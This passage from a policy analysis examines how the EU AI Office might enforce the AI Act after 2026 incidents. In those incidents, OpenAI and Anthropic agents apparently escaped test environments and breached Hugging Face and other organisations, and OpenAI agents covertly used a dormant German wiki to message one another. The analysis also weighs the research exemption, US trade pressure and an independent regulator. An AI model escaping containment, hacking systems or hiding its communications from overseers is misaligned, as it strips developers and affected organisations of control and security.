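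Both accounts can be true, because the Act does not require the Commission to pass incident reports on to members of the Parliament such as Benifei. The Commission had also said little in public. A group representing small technology companies described Europe's response as "silence" the day before the officials spoke (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

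OpenAI had only a short time in which it could have warned the Commission. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, citing Reuters, says the agent left its test environment between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI reportedly did not know about the attack until Hugging Face announced it on 16 July. The Commission therefore most likely learned of OpenAI's role from OpenAI, between 16 July and the company's public statement on 21 July. Hugging Face had already disclosed the breach on its website by then, but without identifying whose models had caused it.

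A warning in that period would have met the Code's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches. It is less certain that OpenAI sent a formal incident report. The official said only that the companies had informed the Commission "bilaterally" and would report more, and that the Commission would see whether it needed to follow up formally.

### The September incidents and the recall statement

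Outside researchers then uncovered older incidents involving OpenAI's agents. They found that the agents had occupied a dormant German-language wiki for two months and written about 18,000 posts there to pass messages to one another. OpenAI confirmed this on 5 September and called it a case of misalignment, meaning that the models had behaved in ways their developer did not intend. According to Cornelißen, researchers disclosed on 11 September that OpenAI agents had attacked RubyGems, a public collection of software for the Ruby programming language, in May.

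The Commission confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had filed an incident report about the wiki. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, would not say when the report had arrived, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The date matters because Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The agents had used the wiki in the spring, and Reuters found that OpenAI's leadership had known for weeks before the company confirmed it.

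It is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the wiki incident. Nobody has shown that the agents stole anything or caused measurable harm, so none of the Code's deadlines clearly applies. OpenAI said the industry had no established standard for disclosing this kind of behaviour, according to PYMNTS, and promised to publish its own disclosure framework within weeks.

OpenAI may have filed the report without accepting that the law covered the incident. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, notes that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. A company can therefore report as a precaution and contest the Commission's authority later.

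At a press briefing on 11 September, Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He said the Commission could evaluate models, demand that companies reduce risks and, in extreme cases, "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not previously publicly raised the possibility of a recall in connection with specific incidents.

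Article 93 expressly allows the Commission to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at William Fry, was therefore wrong when he told MLex (2026), only days before Regnier's warning, that the AI Office could not restrict models on the European market and could at most impose fines. The Commission could use these measures against Sol or Claude models on sale in the EU, but Regnier's warning has little force for the unreleased OpenAI model, which was never on the market. Ordering better containment would be more useful for an unreleased model, but the Commission would first have to evaluate the model and show that the Act applies to it.

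The Commission declined to say which versions of the models were available in the EU. That information would show which models the Commission could withdraw, and it is also central to the dispute over the research exemption.

### The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic

On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the breaches. At that stage, the investigation consisted of requests for information. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the Office had judged the documents insufficient.

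Virkkunen described the Office's requests in two speeches that month without naming any company. The requests covered security, outside evaluation, and how companies monitor the use of their models. The security questions included whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of. These subjects largely match those in the August round of requests to more than 30 companies.

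The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic were probably separate from the August round. Stanciuc, relaying a Bloomberg report, dates them to October and says the Commission wanted more detail on the breaches and on whether they had affected any EU-based organisations. These questions are much more specific than the reported subjects of the August round.

The Commission has not said what was missing from the voluntary documents. Its questions suggest that it did not have a complete account of the incidents or their effects in Europe. It also had reason to doubt that the companies' disclosures were complete, since outsiders had revealed both the wiki and the RubyGems incidents. A formal request gave the Commission more leverage, because a misleading answer can lead to a fine. It was also a step towards an evaluation.

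In November, the news site Rapporteur reported that the Commission had asked both companies for additional information. According to Uuk's summary, the Commission wanted to know how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and their security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming technically harder to monitor.

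The word "additional" could mean that the Commission had sent a second round of formal requests, or that the questions went beyond what the companies had volunteered before October. The questions about incidents and effects in the EU match those that Bloomberg's sources say were in the October requests. The scientific panel, which contributed questions to the requests, had also discussed monitoring with Virkkunen on 9 October. The November report therefore probably gave more detail about the same requests, perhaps with some later questions added. The Commission has not confirmed a second round.

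The question about monitoring could be easier to pursue than the breaches because it partly concerns models already on sale, for which the companies cannot rely on an exemption for pre-release research. OpenAI has said that the reasoning of one such model, GPT-6 Astra, is harder to monitor reliably.

### The research exemption

Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development of AI systems and models before a company places them on the market or puts them into service. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the breach probably falls outside the Act for this reason. OpenAI was running an internal test on an unreleased model, and Küsters reads the duty to report serious incidents as applying only to models on the market.

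The Act's definition of a general-purpose model supports this view because it excludes models used only for research before release. OpenAI's unreleased model may therefore have fallen outside the definition, in which case none of the duties in Article 55 applied to it.

The main counterargument is that Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, release or use. If the duty began only at release, the word "development" would seem to add little. Under the Act's preamble, providers should also evaluate these models before first placing them on the market and take measures throughout the model's life. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

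OpenAI could reply that Article 55 applies only once a model is released. The provider would then have to show that it had dealt with the risks from the model's development, but a company that never released its model would have no duty under the article. This reading gives the word "development" a purpose and fits the exemption better. However, the Commission could not enforce the duty before a dangerous model was released, when the provider could most easily prevent harm.

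The research exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told MLex that the Act should not create a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent leaves a controlled environment and starts operating in the real world. But an accidental escape does not fit well with the Act's definition of real-world testing, which is the temporary testing of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, to gather data and check that the system complies with the law.

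The Commission could argue instead that breaking into another company's systems is not a research activity, even if it began during research. OpenAI could answer that its models were still trying to complete the test. The exemption also requires research to comply with other EU law, so a breach might still violate rules on hacking or data protection, but the AI Office does not enforce those rules.

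The Commission has also said that internal use may count as placing a model on the market. It told MLex that this might apply to the testing at OpenAI and Anthropic, and that it would assess each incident individually.

Under the Commission's guidance, internal use counts if it is essential for providing a product or service to others. Testing is arguably essential to selling a model, but on that reading almost any test before release would count, and the exemption would cover very little. Internal use also counts if it affects the rights of people in the EU. This ground is more promising for the Commission because it would leave most tests exempt.

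Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, wants the Commission to clarify its position as soon as possible. He told MLex that a case-by-case approach was "not enough for legal certainty". If the exemption covers models that escape from tests, he thinks lawmakers would have to update the Act, because the danger arises once the technology exists and not only when the public can use it.

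### The role of the Code of Practice

OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the Code of Practice, which covers much of what happens before release and treats serious cybersecurity breaches as reportable incidents. The Act, by contrast, defines a serious incident by consequences such as death, damage to property, disruption of critical infrastructure or violations of fundamental rights. The Code could therefore have committed OpenAI to reporting the Hugging Face breach even if the law did not clearly require it.

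The Commission cannot fine a company merely for breaking a voluntary promise, but a signatory that ignored the Code could no longer rely on it to prove compliance with the Act.

At a parliamentary hearing in May, the AI Office's director, Lucilla Sioli, said she hoped Anthropic would take all precautions to follow its Code commitments if it released Mythos to the general public, according to IAPP. Anthropic could cite this in its favour because she linked the commitments to a public release, but an answer at a hearing does not determine what the Code or the Act means.

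Küsters proposes that the Commission clarify how companies should report incidents that occur in tests before release, through the Code, guidance on Article 55 or a new mechanism. He compares this with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as on ordinary ones. Changing the Code would be quickest, but it would bind only the companies that sign it. Guidance would cover every provider, but a company could still ask the EU courts to reject the Commission's interpretation.

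Even a clear duty to report would work only if companies noticed what their models were doing. The Next Web points out that outside researchers found the wiki takeover and that existing monitoring missed it. Hugging Face similarly detected the July intrusion before OpenAI reportedly knew about it. Better reporting rules would therefore have to come with better monitoring during tests.

### Released models and victims in the EU

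The Commission has a much stronger case over GPT-5.6 Sol than over the unreleased model. The Digital SME Alliance stresses that Sol is a released product available in Europe, and that OpenAI must secure it and report serious incidents. The research exemption covers only activities before release, so it does not apply to a test of Sol if the model was already on the EU market at the time.

OpenAI might argue that it was testing a version without safeguards, which customers could not use. This would probably not help much, because the Commission treats a provider's later work on a model as part of the same model. A better defence would be that Sol did not cause the breach. OpenAI says the unreleased model was mainly responsible, so the Commission would need to show what Sol contributed or that OpenAI had assessed its risks inadequately.

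Anthropic's position also depends on which Claude models entered the three organisations' systems and whether those models were on the EU market at the time. Anthropic could point out that another organisation supplied the misconfigured test environment. The Commission cannot question that organisation under Article 91, so it may have to rely on Anthropic's account unless the organisation volunteers its own.

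The Act covers foreign companies that place models on the EU market, even if a breach happens elsewhere. Whether an incident harmed anyone in the EU therefore does not by itself determine whether the Act applies. But such harm would make it easier to show a systemic risk at EU level. It would also support the argument that the company's internal use of the model affected people's rights and therefore counted as placing it on the market.

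The wiki incident has the clearest connection to the EU so far. Cornelißen associates the site with the Austrian city of Graz, while MLex describes it as German. Taking over an abandoned website is probably not serious enough to count as a systemic risk on its own, but it could be evidence that OpenAI had lost control of its agents. A breach that exposed Europeans' personal data would be a stronger basis for a case, even if the company holding the data were American.

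| | No known effect in the EU | People or organisations affected in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Model already on the EU market | The research exemption should not apply. The Commission still has to show that the provider broke a duty. | The Commission's strongest case, especially if the harm was serious. |
| Model never released | The Commission's weakest case. It depends on a broad reading of "development" in Article 55. | The Commission can also argue that internal use affected people's rights and counted as placing the model on the market. |

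### Breaches from before August

The timing of the breaches creates another problem for the Commission. The OpenAI incidents and the three that Anthropic found all happened before 2 August 2026. The duties in Article 55 already applied by then, but the Commission could not yet fine model providers.

A company could invoke the principle that authorities may not impose a heavier penalty than the law provided for at the time of the conduct. The Court of Justice accepted in *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005) that this ban on retroactive penalties applies to competition fines, which closely resemble fines under the AI Act. The companies could also cite the Commission's promise to assume good faith if signatories had not carried out all their Code commitments in the first year.

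The Commission could avoid much of this dispute by focusing on conduct after 2 August. A risk assessment that remained inadequate in the autumn would be a continuing breach, and a misleading answer to the October requests would be a new one. If OpenAI had a duty to report the wiki incident and waited until late August or September, at least part of the delay would also fall within the period when the Commission could fine it.

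### The proceedings reported in December

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic. People familiar with the matter said the proceedings could open that month, though the decision could slip to January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was "currently assessing the replies" from both companies. Both accounts can be true, since officials can prepare a case while they read the replies.

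Opening proceedings would be a step towards a possible fine, but would not mean that either company had broken the law. Under the implementing regulation on evaluations and fines, the European Commission can already use its other powers without opening proceedings.

Once it opened proceedings, the Commission would lose the option of urgent interim measures, which the regulation allows only before that point. It would then have to use Article 93 to restrict a model quickly.

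A case limited to Sol and other released models would let the Commission avoid the hardest questions about the research exemption, but it would leave out the model that OpenAI says was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach. If the Commission included that model and imposed a fine, OpenAI could challenge the decision in the EU courts, which would have to decide how far the exemption extends.

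## Independence and political pressure

Article 70 of the AI Act requires national authorities to use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias", but the Act contains no such rule for the AI Office. The Office's decisions are decisions of the Commission, and the most important ones are made by politicians who also negotiate trade deals and set industrial policy.

*Closing the EU Enforcement Gap* (Zenner and Koomen, 2026) says that no equivalent requirement applies to the Commission. This is slightly too strong, because the EU Treaty requires the Commission to be "completely independent" and forbids its members to take instructions from any government. But that rule protects the Commission as a whole. It does not stop a Commissioner from telling the Office's staff to hold back a case, or the College from deciding against a fine.

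EU data protection law sets a stricter standard of independence. In *Commission v Germany* (2010), the Court of Justice held that German data protection authorities lacked the "complete independence" EU law required because regional governments supervised them, and the mere risk of political influence was enough to breach the requirement. The AI Office would fail this standard because it is part of the European Commission, regardless of how it has acted.

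Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, proposed an AI office with its own legal personality, funding and staff, according to PYMNTS's *MEPs push for new office to enforce the EU's AI rulebook*. It would have been independent but accountable to the Parliament and the member states. The final Act kept the name but left the office inside the Commission.

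Critics of this arrangement fear that a department that promotes AI will police it badly, that politicians will delay or soften cases, and that companies will shape the rules they have to follow. The evidence is strongest for the fear that politicians will delay cases.

### Promoting and policing AI

Four of the Office's six units fund AI or encourage its use, and the wider Commission also both promotes and regulates AI. McNeil describes the enforcement team as part of a "tech sovereignty" strategy that combines digital regulation with economic ambition. In the week before the Office's powers took effect, the EU fined large technology companies and announced record investment in AI infrastructure.

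The mix could lead the Commission to spare companies to help AI grow in Europe, or to punish American ones to help their European competitors. Mariniello (2026) takes both dangers seriously in *The case for a European Union digital enforcement authority*, a policy brief for the Brussels think tank Bruegel. He counted how often the phrase "protect European" appeared in Commission documents on the digital economy, and found that the average rose from four times a year between 2000 and 2019 to 48 times a year between 2020 and 2025. The increase suggests a change of mood, but word counts are poor evidence of how officials treat a particular company.

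Zenner and Koomen add that the Commission needs national governments' support for its laws and budget, which gives it a reason to spare the companies they favour. The Commission has not named the recipients of its August requests, so outsiders cannot test for such favouritism by comparing its treatment of the French developer Mistral AI with its treatment of OpenAI.

There is also a good argument for keeping the two jobs together, since people who enforce a law learn where it fails and can help rewrite it. Mariniello expects the Commission's proposals on AI to get noticeably worse if it loses the Office's experts. Zenner and Koomen reply that working in the same institution has not made the Commission coherent, since the AI Office and the teams for online platforms have struggled to coordinate on deepfakes.

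No public evidence shows that any of the AI Office's units that promote AI has interfered in an enforcement case. But the Office's first cases are only a few months old, and such interference would leave little evidence.

### Pressure from Washington

In April 2025, before the EU's rules on general-purpose AI models applied, the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to oppose the draft Code of Practice. The Commission published the Code anyway in July, about ten weeks after the AI Act's deadline.

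Most American threats since then have concerned two other laws, the Digital Services Act (DSA) and the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which regulates dominant "gatekeeper" platforms such as Google Search. President Trump threatened in August 2025 to sanction officials who enforce the DSA, according to Bruegel's *It is time for an independent European Digital Authority* (2025). In December 2025, the month the Commission fined X, the United States restricted visas for Thierry Breton, formerly the responsible Commissioner.

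That month the US Trade Representative also threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies. Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax* reported that Mistral AI was on the list of possible targets. If the EU fined an American AI laboratory, Mistral, Europe's leading AI laboratory, could therefore lose its access to American customers.

The dispute intensified again days before the AI Office gained its powers. On 21 July 2026, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported calls for an investigation under Section 301 of the US Trade Act, which lets the president respond to unfair trade practices with tariffs. Two days later, the Commission fined Google €890 million under the DMA, of which €460 million was for favouring Google's own services in search results and €430 million was for restrictions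 in its app store (European Commission, *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act*, 2026).

When Teresa Ribera, the Commissioner for competition, announced the fine, she said the Commission was "bound by the law", Common Dreams reported. The US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, called the fine the latest step in an "increasingly aggressive approach" (USTR, *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the European Union Creating Uncertainty*, 2026). The next day Trump promised an immediate Section 301 investigation and predicted a substantial tariff (Hallam, *Trump threatens EU with tariff probe over Google, tech fines*, 2026). According to Brandsit's *The dispute over Google could trigger another trade war* (2026), the investigation had still not appeared on the official list by 27 July.

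Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, warned in Bertuzzi's *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* that the US administration might treat enforcement in AI cases "as an attack on US commercial interests", as it had with the Digital Markets Act.

#### Whether the threats have worked

There are three reported cases in which trade politics delayed a decision against an American company:

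- In 2025 the Commission postponed its DMA decisions against Apple and Meta after US tariff threats, according to Zenner and Koomen. It fined both companies that April.
- In September 2025 it postponed a fine for Google's advertising business. The news service MLex attributed this to the trade Commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, while a source told Euronews that the initiative came from Bjoern Seibert, chief of staff to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen. The Commission imposed the fine, €2.95 billion, later the same week. Šefčovič declined to discuss confidential procedures but said he "fully supports" the investigation, according to the Financial Times' *Donald Trump threatens retaliatory tariffs after EU hits Google with €2.95bn fine*.
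- In early 2026 von der Leyen personally directed the delay of a fine over Google Search that officials had already prepared, Zenner and Koomen write. More than 30 civil society organisations called this a capitulation to US pressure. If this was the case that ended in July, the delay lasted months.

The Commission eventually fined the company in all three cases, so the threats seem to have delayed the fines but not prevented them. Outsiders cannot tell whether the threats also made the fines smaller or kept the Commission from opening other cases.

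Delay would do more damage in AI than in these cases. Google Search will still exist in a year, but a laboratory may replace a model within months, so postponing an order to restrict the model could make the order pointless.

While it prepares cases against OpenAI and Anthropic, the Commission is also seeking an agreement on AI with their government. The Financial Times, as summarised by Uuk, reported in November 2026 that the EU was renewing its push for a global AI pact, hoping that Trump's midterm losses would make agreement easier. There is a precedent for mixing enforcement with negotiation. Greer confirmed in April 2026 that he was discussing the DMA with the Commission, according to *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026), a report from ITIF, a Washington think tank. The Democrats' control of Congress may soften Washington's tone, but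 Trump's administration still controls Section 301 investigations.

### The June 2026 export restrictions

The US government can also cut Europeans off from American models. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed letter", which imposes a licence requirement on one company without a general rule. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner, including its own foreign employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). Anthropic switched both models off that night, according to Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026).

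The government did not publish the letter, but Anthropic said it cited "national security authorities", according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The Commerce Department ended the restriction on 30 June, after 18 days, according to Digital Policy Alert's *United States government adopted export control directive to suspend access* (2026).

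Nothing suggests that the order was a response to EU regulation. Bertuzzi links it to concerns about the models' hacking abilities. But the order showed that the US government can remove a model from the European market within hours by writing to one company, whereas a Section 301 tariff requires an investigation first. The Commission has to take this power into account when it considers a large fine.

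The order also points to a legal conflict that the AI Act does not settle. If the Commission demanded access to a model for an evaluation while a US order forbade it, the provider would have to break one law or the other. The Commission could fine the provider for refusing, but only if it acted intentionally or negligently, and obeying an order from its own government would be a strong defence.

Export controls are an expensive way to put pressure on Brussels, however, since Anthropic had to cut off its American customers too.

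### The campaign to pause the Act

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral AI, asked the Commission to suspend much of the Act for two years, covering both the duties for general-purpose models and the rules for high-risk systems. Within days a Commission spokesman ruled out any pause, and the duties for models took effect on schedule that August.

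The Commission held its position on high-risk systems for about four and a half months, until 19 November 2025, when it proposed postponing those rules in the AI omnibus. Niestadt (2026), in a briefing for the European Parliament, mentions late appointments of national authorities and missing technical standards among the reasons. The Parliament and the member states reached a provisional agreement in May 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement*, 2026), and the law took effect in July. As Christoph had expected, it kept the August 2026 date for enforcing the rules on general-purpose AI models.

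The companies therefore got about half of what they had asked for. One explanation is that model providers had the Code of Practice to follow, while makers of high-risk systems were still waiting for their standards. Another is political, since the high-risk rules affect thousands of European businesses, but most of the leading model developers are American.

The omnibus is weak evidence that the AI Office gives in to pressure, because the Parliament and the member states changed the law openly. They could have done the same if an independent agency had been enforcing it. But the Commission proposed the change, and did so soon after promising companies that there would be no pause.

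An early compromise text in the negotiations would have obliged the Office to open proceedings if it reasonably suspected that an AI system under its supervision broke the rules. The next draft only allowed it to do so, according to Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers*. An obligation would have made it harder to shelve a case quietly. For models, the Commission has always had discretion over whether to open proceedings.

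### Lobbying over the Code of Practice

In April 2025 two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, found that the drafters of the Code had held separate workshops with the large model providers, while civil society groups had fewer ways to take part. The Act itself allows some inequality. Under Article 56, the AI Office may invite all providers to help draw up a code, while civil society, academics and others only "may support the process".

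The drafts of the code of practice changed in ways that companies wanted. The third draft, from March 2025, moved large-scale discrimination from the list of risks that every signatory must assess to a list of further risks to consider. It is hard to say how much of this was due to lobbying. The drafters may have thought discrimination easier to tackle in particular applications than in a model.

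The companies said the Code was still too strict. Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the company refused to sign because of legal uncertainties and measures that went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". Google signed, but its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, warned that the Act and the Code could slow down AI in Europe. OpenAI has been friendlier, and its policy head for the region, Tom Duff Gordon, told Bertuzzi that the company had "collaborated closely" with the Commission on the Code.

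The evidence suggests that companies won changes on particular points because they attended more of the meetings, not that they controlled the process. If they had controlled it, Meta would have had little reason not to sign the Code, and the Code would be unlikely to require unredacted safety reports.

They also have more money than anyone else in the debate. Zenner and Koomen report that the digital industry's spending on lobbying in Brussels rose 56%, from €97 million in 2021 to €151 million in 2025. The five largest American platforms together met with the Commission more than once a day. These figures cover all digital laws, so they do not show how much of the lobbying concerned the Code.

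Research on other regulators gives some reason for concern that lobbying could weaken the AI Office's enforcement. Mariniello cites a study of American banks which found that regulators were 44.7% less likely to take action against banks that lobbied them. Unlike bank supervisors, who have long experience and established rules, the AI Office is new, gets much of its information from the companies it regulates, and still has to decide what the Act's broader duties mean in practice.

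### The record under the Digital Services Act

The DSA is the closest precedent, because the same department enforces it against many of the same companies. Its duties for the largest platforms applied from late August 2023. The case against X, the first that the Commission opened, went as follows:

| Step | Date | Time since the duties applied |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proceedings | December 2023 | 4 months |
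| Preliminary findings | July 2024 | 11 months |
| Fine of €120 million | December 2025 | 27 months |

The Commission also opened cases against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta in the first half of 2024. None of the early cases led to a fine in the first year. In one case, TikTok promised to withdraw a programme that paid users for watching videos, and the Commission closed the case after 105 days by making the promise binding. The AI Act allows similar commitments for models with systemic risk.

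If the Commission opens a case against OpenAI or Anthropic in December 2026, it will have taken about as long to do so as it did with X. At the same pace, a fine would follow around November 2028.

Press reports in July 2025 linked the long wait in the X case to trade talks with Washington. French President Emmanuel Macron later accused the Commission of being reluctant to take on large American companies, and the Socialists in the European Parliament reportedly asked for a formal inquiry into the Commission's enforcement of the DSA. But a two-year wait is not unusual for a first case under a new law when the defendant is likely to appeal. In March 2026 Mariniello found no evidence that the Commission had enforced the DSA, the DMA or the AI Act incorrectly, but added that failure to act is very hard to prove because only the people involved know which cases they dropped.

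Zenner and Koomen think the X fine was too small to change the company's behaviour, but later penalties may have been much larger. CEPA, an American think tank, put total DSA-related fines at €1.28 billion after the Google decision in July 2026. If that is right, more than 90% of the total came from decisions made after the X fine, while US threats were growing.

### The case for a separate agency

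An agency outside the Commission could give its leaders protection that the AI Office's director lacks. Mariniello points to two EU bodies with the power to fine companies: the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) and the Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA), which is still being set up. ESMA's chair serves for five years, renewable once, and can lose the post only for serious misconduct or for no longer being able to meet the conditions of the role. Both agencies can charge fees to the firms they supervise, which makes them less dependent on politicians for money. The AI Act does not require model providers to pay fees.

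Distance from trade policy is probably the strongest argument for independence. In the Bruegel brief, Mariniello illustrates it with a game in which the EU decides whether to enforce its rules and the United States decides whether to impose a tariff. Enforcement brings the EU a benefit *B* and costs the United States *L*. A tariff costs the EU *D*(EU) and the United States *D*(US). He assumes that *B* is larger than *L* and that a tariff would cost the EU more than it gains from enforcement.

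With *B* = 3, *L* = 2, *D*(EU) = 5 and *D*(US) = 4, for example, the results are:

| | US imposes a tariff | US imposes no tariff |
|---|---|---|
| EU enforces | EU −2, US −6 | EU 3, US −2 |
| EU does not enforce | EU −5, US −4 | EU 0, US 0 |

The EU is better off enforcing regardless of what the United States does, and the United States is better off without a tariff in either case, so the natural outcome is enforcement and no tariff. If Washington credibly threatens a tariff whenever the EU enforces, the EU has to choose between −2 for enforcing and 0 for not enforcing, so it gives in. If an independent agency enforces the rules and the Commission cannot stop it, only the top row, where the EU enforces, remains. A tariff would then leave the United States with −6 instead of −2 and could not prevent enforcement.

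The argument assumes that a president sees tariffs as harmful, but one who thinks they help the country, or win votes, would not. Washington could also threaten the governments and members of parliament who can change the law or cut the agency's powers. Mariniello himself mentions that the US State Department threatened the United Kingdom in January 2026 over an investigation of X by Ofcom, a regulator the British government does not control. He considers such threats empty in the long run, but a government may have to endure a costly tariff before Washington agrees.

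#### The plan for a Digital Enforcement Agency

Zenner and Koomen have published the most detailed proposal that includes AI models. They would turn the European Health and Digital Executive Agency, which manages EU spending programmes, into a Digital Enforcement Agency for AI, platforms and data. According to Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU needs European digital agency to close enforcement gap, experts say*, Zenner runs the office of Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, and Koomen is an independent analyst.

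The new agency would investigate companies and decide on fines. It would have 450 to 500 staff, ten for each company it supervises in each field, with about 140 working on general-purpose models and data. That is roughly twice the number in the AI Office's two enforcing units in July 2026. Most of the staff would move from the Commission. Each stage of a case would have a fixed deadline, and outside advisers would have to disclose their work for the companies the agency supervises.

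The Commission would still decide which models pose systemic risk. Zenner and Koomen want to keep this political choice separate from technical enforcement, but political pressure could still influence the choice. A Commission that wanted to protect a company could decline to designate its model, or accept weak arguments that a model above the compute threshold is harmless.

Funding would also need more thought. One proposal is to charge fees like those under the Digital Services Act, which caps them at 0.05% of a company's worldwide annual net income. A company with an annual profit of €10 billion would pay at most €5 million, and one that makes a loss would pay nothing. Such fees are a poor way to fund the supervision of AI developers that spend heavily on growth. Fees based on turnover or training compute would work better.

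### The case against an agency

EU case law limits how much discretion an agency may have. In *Meroni* (1958), the Court of Justice held that an EU institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers to an outside body, but not discretion wide enough to amount to making policy. The Court relaxed this limit in 2014, when it let the European Securities and Markets Authority keep its power to ban short selling (betting that a share price will fall). It held that an agency may exercise some discretion if the law sets precise conditions and courts can review its decisions.

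Much of the AI Office's work would pass that test, such as demanding documents, testing models and checking whether a company has published its training summary. Judging whether a laboratory has reduced a risk enough is harder, because the Act does not specify how much risk is acceptable. An early decision on that question would set policy for the whole industry. Lawmakers could reduce the problem by writing more precise criteria, but those rules would go out of date sooner.

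Mariniello considers the legal risk lower for the AI Act than for the DMA, but he still advises against an agency for AI at present because the rules are changing too quickly and the Commission would lose expertise it needs to revise them. He recommends an agency only for the DSA, since it is more settled and attracts the most political pressure.

An agency would also take years to set up. AMLA needs about four years from its founding to full operation, and Mariniello expects three to four for a DSA agency. The AI Act requires the Commission to evaluate the Office's powers and resources by August 2028, and to assess by August 2029 whether the EU needs an agency. If lawmakers waited for the second report and then took two years to agree, an agency might start work around 2035. Zenner and Koomen want to speed this up by including their plan in the negotiations on the EU budget for 2028–2034.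 Their blueprint calls for a founding law and amendments to several other laws, although they present the plan as needing no standalone legislative proposal.

The Commission has leverage that a small agency would lack. It can investigate the same company under competition law, the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act, so a company that ignores one department risks action by others. Its members can also respond publicly to a foreign government. This leverage helps only if the Commission is willing to use it, and the delayed Google fines are a reason to doubt that it is.

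Formal independence does not guarantee results either. Ireland's data protection authority is independent by law and supervises most of the large American platforms. Zenner and Koomen cite the campaigner Max Schrems, who says the authority has never completed an inquiry into Google. They also note that Ireland appointed a former Meta lobbyist to help lead it. Mariniello reports that research on competition authorities links independence to better enforcement, but that the effect disappears where governments keep control behind the scenes.

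### Halfway measures

Some reforms would not require an agency. *EU Regulation and Institutions for Digital Competitiveness* (2025), by the Brussels think tank CERRE, recommends that the Commission give legislation, enforcement, evaluation and industrial strategy to separate teams. More ambitiously, it suggests splitting the Commission into a political executive, a regulator and a body for the internal market. Zenner and Koomen note that CERRE's members include several companies that a digital regulator would supervise, though this does not make the idea worse.

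| Proposal | Who would decide on fines for AI models | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Separate teams inside the Commission (CERRE) | The Commission | Internal reorganisation |
| A forum of digital regulators (Zenner and Koomen's first step) | The Commission | Amendments to existing laws |
| An agency for the DSA only (Mariniello) | The Commission | A change to the DSA and three to four years |
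| A Digital Enforcement Agency (Zenner and Koomen's second step) | The agency's board | A founding law and changes to several others |

The quickest reform would be to separate enforcement from promotion, for example by moving the AI Office staff who investigate providers out of the directorate that also funds AI. This would deal with the conflict between the two roles, but von der Leyen or the College of Commissioners could still delay a decision. Publicity would help more against such delays. The Commission could set itself deadlines for each stage of a case and explain any missed deadline to the Parliament. Officials would then find it easier to resist a request to wait.

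The larger plans face strong opposition. Bertuzzi reports that the Commission and national governments are reluctant to give up powers, and that national governments do not want to pay for a new body. Ministers from 13 countries nevertheless discussed a single EU digital regulator in October 2025, according to Mariniello.

### The dispute over priorities

Even if the Office were fully independent, it would have to choose which cases to pursue. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) Europe, a digital rights group, fears that this year's hacking incidents will draw all the attention to cyberattacks and loss of control. She told Bertuzzi that enforcement "should not be headline-driven" and should also cover fundamental rights and harms to society. In November 2026 the AI Act's Advisory Forum elected her one of its two chairs, so the Office will hear this argument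 regularly.

Voss told Bertuzzi that he hopes the Office will not waste its limited capacity on "niche concerns" and will follow the priorities of the Commission's platform regulators. He did not say which concerns he meant. In 2024 he cited warnings about biological weapons and loss of control when he asked for more staff, so he did not necessarily mean catastrophic risks.

The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain want the Commission to go further with the most advanced models. In their November letter, they argued that systemic risk had changed fundamentally that year, as models gained dangerous hacking abilities and attacked European computer systems. They think full enforcement would also benefit European companies.

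These demands conflict less than they seem to, because the work needs different people. A lawyer who checks copyright policies cannot test whether a model can break into a hospital network, so dropping the copyright work would not provide another tester. The demands compete mainly for new posts, money for outside evaluations, and the attention of the few managers who approve every case. There is a good case for putting severe and irreversible harms first when allocating these resources, particularly after models have escaped from tests. Lazaro Cabrera's warning still matters, since discrimination by a widely used model can go on for years without an incident that forces anyone to act.

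The choice also affects how much political pressure the Office will face. If it followed the platform regulators, as Voss suggests, it would move closer to disputes over online speech, where American criticism is strongest. Washington would find it harder to dismiss a case about hacking as protectionism, because it has itself restricted Anthropic's models over the same danger.
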